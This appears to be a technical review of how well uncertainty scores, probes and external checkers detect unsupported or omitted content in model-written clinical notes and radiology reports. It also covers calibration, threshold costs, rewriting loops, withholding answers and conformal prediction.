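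| Diagnosis | Prevalence | Gap from 0.33 | Error, Mistral | Error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 43% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Arrhythmia | 16% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Heart failure | 11% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The match is close, but the Llama figures fit a constant of about 0.36 better, just outside the stated range, so the reported numbers are slightly inconsistent. Either way, the models look better calibrated for sepsis only because sepsis was common in this group. Platt scaling could move every score to 0.43 and bring the error close to zero, but the score would still not help a doctor tell which patients had sepsis.

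Gao and colleagues also trained an XGBoost classifier on embeddings made from the models' last-layer hidden states. For sepsis, its AUROC with Mistral was 0.71, nearly as high as that of a classifier trained on the original measurements. Its calibration error was 0.09, slightly worse than the 0.07 of the uninformative constant. A team choosing between the two by calibration error alone would pick the wrong one. For the two rarer diagnoses, the embedding classifier was better calibrated as well, with errors of 0.06 and 0.13 for Mistral and 0.05 and 0.07 for Llama.

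Part of the classifier's advantage comes from training on the physicians' labels, which the token probabilities did not use. The embeddings may also have simply preserved the laboratory values, in which case the classifier needed no medical judgement from the model. Both models are from 2024 or earlier, and Gao and colleagues tested them on tables converted into sentences rather than on clinical notes. The result shows that a probability for the word "Yes" is not automatically the probability of a disease, but it does not show that token probabilities are always uninformative.

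Asking the models for a percentage worked no better, with an average AUROC of 0.509. For heart failure, Llama's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.77. Adding the patient's sex to the description cut the error to 0.01. Such a large drop probably means Llama's typical percentage moved close to the prevalence, not that Llama became much better at recognising heart failure.

### Differences between specialties and question types

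*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions from 11 specialties. For each question, the models wrote a free-form answer that included the letter of one of four options. Semantic entropy over ten sampled answers had the best combination of discrimination and calibration. Average token probability did poorly on both, much as it had on the open-ended diagnosis questions discussed earlier.

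Models with good discrimination often did not have good calibration. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered only about half of the questions on obstetrics and gynaecology correctly. Its uncertainty separated right from wrong answers better than any other model's, but its calibration was among the worst. In a repeat at a sampling temperature of 1, DeepSeek-R1-70B had both the highest AUROC of the ten models (0.898) and the highest calibration error (0.119). At the original temperature of 0.6, it had been the best calibrated in about half of the specialties. A calibration curve fitted at one sampling temperature may therefore not hold at another.

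Questions about procedures and operations were among the hardest, and those about definitions were the easiest. Models were also worse at separating correct from incorrect answers on the harder types. OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model, was the most accurate on procedures (72%) but had the worst calibration and discrimination there, which an average over all questions would not show.

Testoni and Calixto also tested three OpenAI models with semantic entropy. GPT-4.1 had similar accuracy in cardiology (89%) and gastroenterology (90%), but its AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. With 145 questions per specialty, each AUROC depends on roughly 15 wrong answers, so the true difference could be much smaller. The calibration figures for these models are also doubtful. In speech and language pathology, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 31% and an AUROC of 0.50, yet the reported average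 of its calibration error and Brier score is 0.016. At that accuracy, always predicting a 31% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated but would still give a Brier score of 0.21.

The researchers did not apply temperature scaling or any other correction, partly because the models format their answers differently. A simple adjustment might therefore shrink the calibration gaps between models, but most of the differences in discrimination would remain.

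### Confidence that a model states in words

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 20 medical specialties. After each answer, they prompted the model again for a certainty score from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
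| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. The average calibration error across models ranged from 0.041 for questions on skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The small differences in the table mean little because, with 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would have a calibration error of about 0.02 by chance, and more if its scores were spread over several bins.

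A calibration error of 0.10 does not imply confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions, although Boie and colleagues write that it does. A model that always stated 80% confidence and was right 90% of the time would have the same error. Their main results also omit AUROC, so they do not show how well stated confidence distinguishes mistakes from correct answers.

### What post-training does to token probabilities

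During pre-training, a model learns to predict text. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant, usually with example conversations followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models rate highly. Reports from 2022 and 2023 suggested that base models are fairly well calibrated and that post-training worsens their calibration. More recent experiments with open models have confirmed this and partly explained why.

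Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pre-training should correct calibration errors wherever the correction is easy to learn. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it gave an answer 70%, it could reduce its pre-training loss by lowering that probability. Reinforcement learning does not have this effect because it rewards preferred answers rather than accurate probabilities. In more than 650 tests on mathematics and trivia, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and one trained only on example conversations were better calibrated than one that had also gone through preference training. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, even in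 base models, which became underconfident.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran each post-trained model on MMLU with and without its chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into turns, and measured the effect on the probabilities of the answer letters.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
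|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised the calibration error by 13 percentage points on average, and the template added almost three more. Accuracy rose by about four points. The small Gemma model with its template was right 58% of the time, so a calibration error of 0.42 is about what it would get by giving every chosen answer a probability of 1. Temperature scaling can lower such probabilities, but it works well only if they still differ between easy and hard questions. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) finds that many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one label for almost every question, which makes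 the score useless for identifying individual mistakes.

Post-training does not always damage calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without a loss of accuracy. A hospital that scores finished notes can also avoid much of the problem by using a base model, since the scoring model doesn't have to generate text. The hospital would still need to calibrate the scores against labels that show whether the record supports what the notes say.

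If the hospital uses a post-trained model, it may matter whether the note appears as the model's own reply or in the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer in each position and asked whether it was correct. The probability of "true" averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the calibration error by 10 points. The experiment used exam answers, but the change is easy to try on clinical notes. The team should choose the format before fitting a calibration curve, and refit the curve whenever the model or format changes.

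## Testing the scores on clinical and other specialised text

A score that works well on the notes used to develop it may fail on notes from another hospital, or even from another patient. A fair test needs labelled clinical text that was not used to develop the score, and such text is scarce. Xiao and colleagues used two sets of discharge summaries that, as far as they know, are the only public clinical summaries in which experts have marked unsupported spans.

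### Dividing and scoring the notes

A team should divide its data by patient, so that everything written about one person goes into only one of the training, calibration and test sets. Dividing by document can put text about the same patient in more than one set. In the model-written set, each hospital course has five summaries. If Xiao and colleagues chose their training pairs (80% of the total) at random, a test summary had a 99.9% chance of sharing its hospital course with at least one training summary. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training a detector for machine-written X-ray reports on reports for 231 patients and testing it on reports for 58 others.

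The team should also not use the test set until it has chosen the layer, the features and the threshold. Otherwise it will tend to pick the version that happens to suit those notes. Rathmayr and colleagues report scoring about 944 configurations on the test portion of RAGTruth. To estimate the effect, they repeatedly picked the best of 84 combinations on a random half of the test data and scored it on the other half. Picking the best had inflated the AUROC by only 0.002 and F1 by 0.007, but that test set has 2,700 responses. With 20 summaries, the same practice could inflate the results much more.

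A token-level measure gives a ten-token error ten times the weight of a single wrong digit, while a span-level measure counts each error once. However, a method that flagged every word would find every erroneous span, so the team should report the share of these spans with at least one flagged token together with the number of false flags per note.

A test on clinical text should also measure AUROC within each note, as Snel and Oh did within each response, because a reader uses the scores to compare words in one document. Pooling different kinds of text can make a score look better than it is. Rathmayr and colleagues tested MiniCheck, a model that judges whether a source supports a text. Its AUROC was 0.663 on all RAGTruth responses together but only 0.490 to 0.605 within each of the three tasks. Some tasks produce more errors than others, so the pooled AUROC can rise simply because scores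 differ between tasks, even if they are no better at finding errors within each task.

Errors within a note are correlated, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole patients or documents, not tokens. The intervals will be wide. If a method finds 16 of the roughly 23 unsupported spans in 20 model-written summaries, its recall is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 84% even if the spans are assumed to be independent.

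### Ruling out simpler explanations

A useless method can score well on one measure. *HalluScan* (2026) includes a baseline that labels everything as hallucinated, which gives it perfect recall and a precision equal to the prevalence of hallucinations. A method that never flags anything would be 97.95% accurate on the tokens of the model-written discharge summaries.

A new method also needs baselines trained on the same labels, such as a linear probe and a classifier given only the note's text. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of these, the model's input contained both a correct and a false answer, so a method could do well just by comparing wording. A simple measure of word overlap with the correct answer had an AUROC of 0.98 on one general dataset, 0.89 on legal questions and 0.71 on medical questions. This measure uses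 the correct answer, which nobody has for a new note, but the comparison is fair because the other methods' input contained it too. Planted errors in clinical notes could create a similar shortcut if the model that inserts them has a recognisable style.

On RAGTruth, where the input contains no answer key, all 22 methods had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the dataset is unsolved for methods based on a model's internal activations, but the simple probes of Rathmayr and colleagues did far better on the same dataset. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on only 400, though one of their probes had 49,164 inputs. They tested on the other 100 responses in their sample, so few that an uninformative score would typically have an AUROC anywhere from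 0.38 to 0.62. If a method fails a clinical test on a few dozen notes, that is equally weak evidence that it cannot work.

Answer length is another possible shortcut. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), length alone had an average AUROC of 0.671 on three question sets with a Llama model, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. In Rathmayr and colleagues' data, length had an AUROC of 0.712 on question answering but only 0.515 on summaries, so it does not explain why their probes work on summaries.

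For single tokens, the equivalent shortcuts are word rarity, word type and position in the note. A team can train a classifier on these features alone and see how much the full method adds. It can also compare each unsupported drug name only with supported drug names of similar frequency. Finally, it can shuffle the labels and retrain, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu did 30 times for their highest scores. The AUROC should then fall to about 0.5, and a higher value suggests a leak between the training and test data.

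### The arithmetic of rare errors

On medical questions, the best probe by Obeso and colleagues found 71% of hallucinated entities and wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. The table shows how a detector with the same rates would perform on 10,000 tokens from discharge summaries, given the prevalence of hallucinated tokens in each annotated set.

| | Doctor-written (7.33% unsupported) | Model-written (2.05% unsupported) |
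|---|---|---|
| Unsupported tokens | 733 | 205 |
| Unsupported tokens flagged | 520 | 146 |
| Supported tokens flagged | 927 | 980 |
| Precision | 36% | 13% |

In a model-written summary of 113 tokens, the detector would flag about 13 tokens, and fewer than two of them would be unsupported. This calculation uses entity-level rates for illustration, and token-level rates would differ. The probe may rarely flag words such as "the", which would lower the false-positive rate. But it may also find fewer errors, because Obeso and colleagues trained it on facts about the world, not on whether a patient's record supports a statement.

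In general, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and prevalence $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 5.6% on the doctor-written summaries and to 1.5% on the model-written ones.

AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on prevalence. Strictly, the many supported tokens leave it unchanged, although Xiao and colleagues write that they inflate it. AUROC is less useful here because it averages over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, while a hospital with few errors could use only rates up to one or two percent.

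AUPRC depends on prevalence, so it is meaningful only next to its chance level. Hallucinated tokens can be much more common in general benchmarks than in clinical text. Token counts in *External Observers May See More Clearly* show that 29% and 59% of the tokens were hallucinated in two test sets of answers from small models. Random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.59 on the second set. The best result of Xiao and colleagues on doctor-written summaries was nearly the same, 0.60, but chance there is 0.07.

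Error prevalence also depends on which model writes the notes. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) counts errors in 100 discharge summaries from each of several open models. Phi3's summaries contained 150 unsupported facts and 111 incorrect or contradicted ones, while DeepSeek-v2's contained 46 and 102. Switching from one model to the other would change both the number and the mix of errors. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, flagging performed worse when errors were rarer. Their best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on the whole test set, where 34.9% of responses contained an error, but only about 0.40 on responses from the two models with error rates near 10%.

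### Evidence from radiology reports

Outside discharge summaries, most of the clinical evidence comes from machine-written reports on chest X-rays. The task differs from checking a summary because the source is an image. Researchers usually treat the radiologist's report as complete and correct, so a true finding that the radiologist left out can count as an error.

Hardy and colleagues used reports by MedVersa, a model that generates written findings from X-rays. They split each report into single findings and had GPT-4o judge whether the radiologist's report fully supported each one. Their detector, ReXTrust, uses a small attention network to combine MedVersa's layer 16 hidden states for all the tokens in a finding into one score. The table gives results for the 58 test patients.

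| Method | What it uses | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXTrust | Hidden states, trained on labels | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| ReXTrust without attention between tokens | Hidden states, trained on labels | 0.868 | 0.819 |
| RadFlag | Agreement among sampled reports | 0.800 | 0.743 |
| Entropy | Next-token distributions | 0.736 | 0.685 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Next-token distributions and meaning | 0.654 | 0.569 |

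The second version, which scores each token separately and averages the scores, did only slightly worse. This is encouraging for token-level detection, because most of the signal was available at individual tokens. The labels also matter, since ReXTrust is the only method in the table that learned from marked errors in these reports. It did slightly better on findings that would call for medical action (0.896), but its performance varied by topic. Among findings that it scored with high confidence, F1 was 0.91 for those mentioning pneumonia but 0.62 for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can need emergency treatment.

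RadFlag (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) needs no access to the model's internals. It generates one report at a low temperature and several more at a higher one. GPT-4 counts how many of the extra reports support each sentence in the first, and RadFlag flags sentences with little support. The researchers set the threshold on 300 reports and tested it on another 208. With MedVersa, RadFlag found 28% of the hallucinated sentences, and 73% of its flags were right. With RaDialog, it found 24%, and 71% of its flags were right. Clinicians checked 547 of GPT-4's labels and agreed with 84%.

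RadFlag's precision depends on a very high error rate. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even good models hallucinate in about 40% of sentences, and at that rate RadFlag's results imply that it wrongly flags about 7% of correct sentences. Ye and colleagues cite an annotation of 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries, of which only 1.47% contained a hallucination. If RadFlag had the same recall and false-positive rate on such text, only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

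Sampling can also produce scores for both whole reports and single sentences. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) scores a whole report by measuring its factual agreement with sampled reports. For single sentences, it extracts the entities in each sentence and their labels, because comparing every sentence with every sampled report takes too much computation.

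Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, tested whether such detectors still work when a different model writes the reports. They trained a ReXTrust-type detector on reports by the model MAIRA-2. They also fine-tuned two small language models to judge each sentence from the report so far and the clinical context, such as the reason for the X-ray. They then tested all three on reports by another model, CheXagent. The table shows the AUROC.

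| Detector | MAIRA-2 reports | CheXagent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states (ReXTrust type) | 0.819 | 0.411 |
| Text only, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.834 | 0.729 |
| Text only, 3 billion parameters | 0.841 | 0.754 |

On CheXagent's reports, the hidden-state detector labelled every sentence as correct. It still had the highest accuracy of the three (80.5%), because about four in five sentences were correct. Different models arrange their hidden states differently, so a classifier fitted to one model can't be expected to work on another's hidden states. Hidden states can still be useful on another model's text if one fixed model processes all the text. Obeso and colleagues, and Rathmayr and colleagues, use this approach and lose little accuracy.

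The small advantage of the text-only detectors on MAIRA-2 reports is within the margin of error, but it is still surprising because these detectors have no access to the X-ray. They cannot check whether a finding is present, so they must rely on which sentences tend to be wrong in a given context. If this is enough to match a hidden-state detector, the hidden-state detector may also rely largely on such patterns. The labels came from a model that is 80% accurate on its own test set, and both kinds of detector may have learned some of its mistakes.

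### Other notes, languages and fields

Reverse Probing has no results yet on progress notes, which clinicians write each day during a hospital stay. These notes are particularly difficult for a method that compares predictions with and without the record, because doctors often copy text from the previous day's note. If the record includes that note, the copied text will look well supported even when it is out of date.

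When an AI scribe drafts a visit note from a conversation, the source is everyday speech but the note uses medical terms. The scoring model therefore has to recognise that "I get puffed on the stairs" supports "exertional dyspnoea". A weaker model might give the correct term a low support score. Piya and Beheshti used their attention signal on notes in the common SOAP format (the patient's account, examination findings, assessment and plan). They evaluated the revised summaries with automatic measures, model judges and people. These evaluations do not establish how often the signal identified the right words.

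Tests on visit notes also need a more accurate reference than clinicians' own notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Invented content can also be very plausible. In their earlier audit of three commercial scribe products, two documented physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations.

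There is little evidence for other languages. Liang and Wang leave cross-lingual use of their token probes to future work. Dentan and colleagues covered four languages, but only on general text. The token probabilities of small models were close to useless on Chinese medical exam questions.

The probes of Obeso and colleagues can flag invented details in legal text, such as a false location in an account of a case, but this does not show that the probes transfer to a new field, because their training data already included legal and scientific topics. Simple word overlap scored 0.89 on legal questions, which is another reason to distrust high scores there. Obeso and colleagues also acknowledge that many errors concern the relation between real things. For example, a brief may cite a real case for a rule that the court did not establish, or an article may credit a real experiment with a result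 it did not have. Neither error involves a false name. Clinical notes have the same problem when they link a real drug with the wrong reason for taking it.

### Checkers that read the record

A hospital can have a separate program compare the note with the record instead of using a model's internal signals. The program can be an entailment model such as MiniCheck, which predicts whether the source implies a statement, a language-model judge, which reads both documents and answers a question about them, or a retrieval agent, which searches the record for evidence on each statement. Rathmayr and colleagues compared several checkers on the same 2,700 RAGTruth responses. The scores are for whole responses, and the times are per response on an Nvidia A100 unless stated otherwise.

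| Checker | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms on an older GPU |
| Qwen2.5-3B as a judge | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large, a trained span detector | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large with the 14B probe | 0.924 | 0.820 | at least 198 ms |

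The probes and LettuceDetect had an advantage because they learned from RAGTruth's own training labels. The judge was very small and almost never labelled a response as unsupported. A larger judge did much better on single sentences in Bouke's test. The table shows that a text-only detector can compete with hidden-state probes if it has the same training data. LettuceDetect marks spans directly, so it is an obvious method to compare with any token-level score on clinical notes.

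Retrieval agents can use much more of the chart. In CuraView, Ye and colleagues turn a patient's tables and notes into a graph that links diagnoses, drugs, test results and dates. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model then grades how well the relevant part of the graph supports each sentence in the discharge summary. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients not used in training, the model found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the sentences it marked as contradictions were correctly marked. CuraView's F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.64 and 0.63 for two simpler checkers.

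This result comes from errors that a separate agent planted in real summaries, for example by changing aspirin 81 mg to 325 mg. The detector was trained on errors from the same agent. Like the probes of CH-Wang and colleagues, it may do worse on natural errors. The precision also depends on how many errors the agent planted. If a quarter of the test sentences contained a contradiction, the false-positive rate would be about 9%. At that rate, precision would drop to about 13% on text with hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences.

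External checking takes more computation as the text gets longer. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence may contain tens of claims, each of which can require several searches and model calls. Reverse Probing needs two passes however many claims the summary contains. For a discharge summary, though, the extra computation may be worthwhile because a retrieval agent can find a home medication elsewhere in the chart, which avoids a common false flag, and can show the reviewer the entry that contradicts a dose. A token score marks the suspicious word more precisely but doesn't show why it was flagged.

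The clinical comparisons are too old or too indirect to show which approach is more accurate. GPT-4 missed most of the error spans that Hegselmann and colleagues asked it to mark, but the model is now old and the task required exact boundaries. Fox and colleagues tested a more recent judge on 300 physician-labelled clinical texts, about half of which contained one wrong statement. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the judge found 51.3% of the faulty texts. It had no source document, so it had to detect errors using medical knowledge and the rest of the text.

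### Missing statements

A token-level score gives a number to each token in the text, so it cannot flag a fact that the text leaves out. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy during a consultation, but the note omits it. Every word in the note may still be supported, so even a perfect detector of unsupported words would give low scores throughout.

A program that instead looks for places where the scoring model gave the omitted allergy a high probability may find none, because a note can mention an allergy in many places and wordings, and the model may give it only a low probability at each one. It is also normal for something with a low probability not to appear, since every note leaves out most of what it could have said. A score can help only if the omission changes the meaning of a word that remains, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia".

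Omissions are too common to ignore. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. Ye and colleagues cite annotated clinical summaries in which the omission rate was 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate.

External judges can in principle notice omissions because they read the source as well as the note. To test this, Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that differed in one fact. They extracted the facts from each transcript, corrected the clinician's note to match, and then removed, added or altered a single fact. The main test had 293 pairs with an omission and 202 with added or altered content, from 112 consultations. Eight versions of a judge scored the notes. The versions differed in whether the prompt asked about missing content, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight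 times.

The judges scored the faulty note worse than its correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. In practice, a judge has no correct version to compare the note with. The table shows how often several methods flagged notes with an omission and how often they flagged complete notes.

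| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge giving a score, best version | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Judge giving a yes-or-no verdict, best version | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts and checks each | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Rewording the prompt and taking more votes changed how often the judges flagged a note but hardly helped them tell the two kinds of note apart. Fox and colleagues argue that a question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check. The last two methods instead list the facts that the transcript establishes and then check whether each one is in the note.

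The improvement is clear, but both methods still miss most omissions. The comparison also favours them somewhat, because the final prompt had a budget for step-by-step reasoning that the ordinary judges lacked, and Fox and colleagues chose the flagging rules for the last two methods after seeing results. On a smaller held-out set, the separate checks performed similarly, finding 20.6% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms. The single prompt cost about a tenth as much per note, but the separate checks identify the missing fact and its severity, so a clinician can correct the note more quickly.

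Judges from another model family also detected added content better than missing content, though one of them caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. People may not show the same gap. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors.

A check for omissions has to start from the source. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a "presence check" for catching omissions, but the check assigns verdicts to statements in the summary, so it never evaluates a fact that the summary leaves out.

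Listing the facts first does not help when a fact is missing from one section of the note but mentioned in another. For example, a note may omit an abnormal finding from the examination section but refer to it in the diagnosis. The program finds the fact and passes the note, although the next doctor would look for it under the examination and find nothing. Neither of the two fact-checking methods could reliably detect such omissions, which may be common, since 32% of the facts in the corrected notes appeared in more than one place.

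## Setting thresholds and choosing what a flag triggers

A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold, and the best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $M$ be the cost of missing an unsupported statement and $N$ the cost of needlessly checking a supported one. If a statement has a calibrated probability $p$ of being unsupported, leaving it unflagged costs $pM$ on average. Flagging it costs $(1-p)N$, assuming that the reviewer always finds the error. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

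$$p > \frac{N}{N+M}.$$

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if missing an error is as bad as making a needless check. In clinical text, missing an error is usually far worse, and how much worse depends on the statement. For example, one might assign a weight of 1 to a needless check, 99 to missing a dose error and 4 to missing a piece of unsupported general advice.

| Statement | Probability of being unsupported | Threshold | Average cost if unflagged | Average cost if flagged |
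|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take metoprolol 25 mg twice a day" | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.97 |
| "Drink plenty of fluids" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The program should flag the dose but not the advice, even though the advice is more than three times as likely to lack support. If reviewers have time for only a few checks, the program should rank statements by the expected benefit of flagging them, not just by the probability that they lack support.

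Reviewers also miss some flagged errors. If they catch a share $r$ of them, the threshold becomes $N/(N+rM)$. With $r = 0.5$, the threshold for doses rises from 0.01 to about 0.02. Too many flags could make reviewers less careful and lower $r$ further, so the formula gives only a starting point.

A team without well-calibrated probabilities can instead compare thresholds by their errors on labelled notes, weighting each missed statement by the number of needless flags it is judged to equal. Suppose the notes contain 20 unsupported statements. A high threshold finds 16 of them and raises 100 needless flags, while a low one finds 18 and raises 250. If the statements are doses and each miss counts as 99 needless flags, the high threshold totals 4 × 99 + 100 = 496 and the low one 2 × 99 + 250 = 448, so the low one is better. If they are general advice and each miss counts as 4, the totals are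 116 and 258, but flagging nothing would total only 80, so the same detector can be worth running on doses but not on general advice.

### Looking up, rewriting and retraining

The burden of a false flag also depends on what the flag triggers. An automatic search of the patient's record takes no clinician time, so a program can start one at a low threshold and send a clinician only the flags that the search does not resolve. In the earlier calculation for 10,000 tokens of model-written summaries, a detector raised 146 correct flags and 980 false ones. If a search cleared 90% of the false flags and wrongly cleared 5% of the correct ones (both rates are invented), 139 correct and 98 false flags would remain, and precision would rise from 13% to 59%. A search can help this much only if it adds information, such as a medication list from another part of the chart.

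A program can also have a model rewrite the flagged text. Seethakantha and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on discharge summaries written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A detector marks suspicious content, the model revises it, and these steps repeat until the detector finds nothing or the program reaches a fixed limit.

The researchers used two detectors, neither of which was a token-level uncertainty score. One, MedCAT, links medical terms in the record and the summary to standard vocabularies and flags summary content that the record does not support. The other was a language model prompted with a list of error types. The researchers also trained the summarization model on pairs of original and revised summaries. Clinicians counted the errors without knowing which system had written each summary.

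| Version | Unsupported facts | Contradicted facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Rewriting without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Rewriting with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Rewriting with the prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Training on pairs from MedCAT | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The drop from 29 to 22 errors could be due to chance. Rewriting can also introduce new errors. Without a detector, the number of unsupported medications rose from one to six, so a program should check the revised text again before anyone relies on it. The model may also delete facts that are true but undocumented, such as a home medication. The clinicians' average rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.95 with the prompted detector, which suggests that the revisions did not remove much useful content, though some individual facts may still have been lost.

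The training method is direct preference optimisation, which needs only pairs of texts in which one is better than the other. For a record $x$, a revised summary $y^+$ and the original summary $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its starting version and $\beta$ controls how strongly the preferences affect it. The loss falls as the model makes the revised summary more likely relative to the original. After training, the model writes its summaries in one go, with no detector and no extra delay.

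Training cut total errors by 48%, entirely by reducing unsupported facts. The number of facts that contradicted the record stayed at eight, more than half of the remaining errors. The detector alone cannot explain this, because rewriting with MedCAT left only one contradiction. These figures are for the better of the two detectors, so they probably overstate the gain from a detector chosen in advance. In two smaller models, training reduced errors from 26 to 13 and from 15 to 13, by a single clinician's count.

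A model trained on a detector's output may learn to write errors that the detector misses. The clinicians' counts guard against this here, but a hospital that trains a model this way should test it with a different detector or human reviewers.

### Withholding an answer

A program can also stop a model from answering when a score passes a threshold. Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. A probe scored each token as the model wrote, and if any score was too high, the program stopped the model and gave a reply such as "I don't know".

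Without this monitoring, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but thresholds low enough to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Out of 100 questions, the model would have given fewer than 24 correct answers without monitoring and fewer than 12 at such a threshold. Obeso and colleagues call this trade-off impractical for users who expect both accuracy and helpfulness.

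Withholding flagged output makes more sense for a single field in a table, such as a tumour stage, because a clinician can fill in the gap from the record. Withholding a discharge summary because of one doubtful word would deprive the clinician of a page of mostly correct text.

### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate. It works with any score, even a badly calibrated one. Suppose a hospital has 19 labelled cases from other patients and wants a list of possible doses that includes the correct one at least 90% of the time, so the allowed error rate $\alpha$ is 0.1.

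For each case, the program calculates a score that is higher when the model gave the correct answer a lower probability, for example one minus that probability. It then takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of the $n$ scores as the threshold. With 19 cases this is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the program lists every dose with a probability of at least 0.15 for a new patient. The list contains all three doses if their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but only the first if they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

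The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case comes from the same population as the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it is one of the 18 smallest is 18/20, or 90%. This argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Cases drawn at random from one stable population are exchangeable.

The 90% is an average over patients. If one patient in ten is in intensive care, a method could include the correct dose for only 45% of intensive-care patients and 95% of other patients, and still reach 90% overall. Calibrating separately for each group solves this, but leaves fewer labelled cases for setting each threshold.

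A valid list can also be too long to be useful, since a list of every possible dose always includes the right one. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found a milder form of this problem in medical images, where the prediction sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

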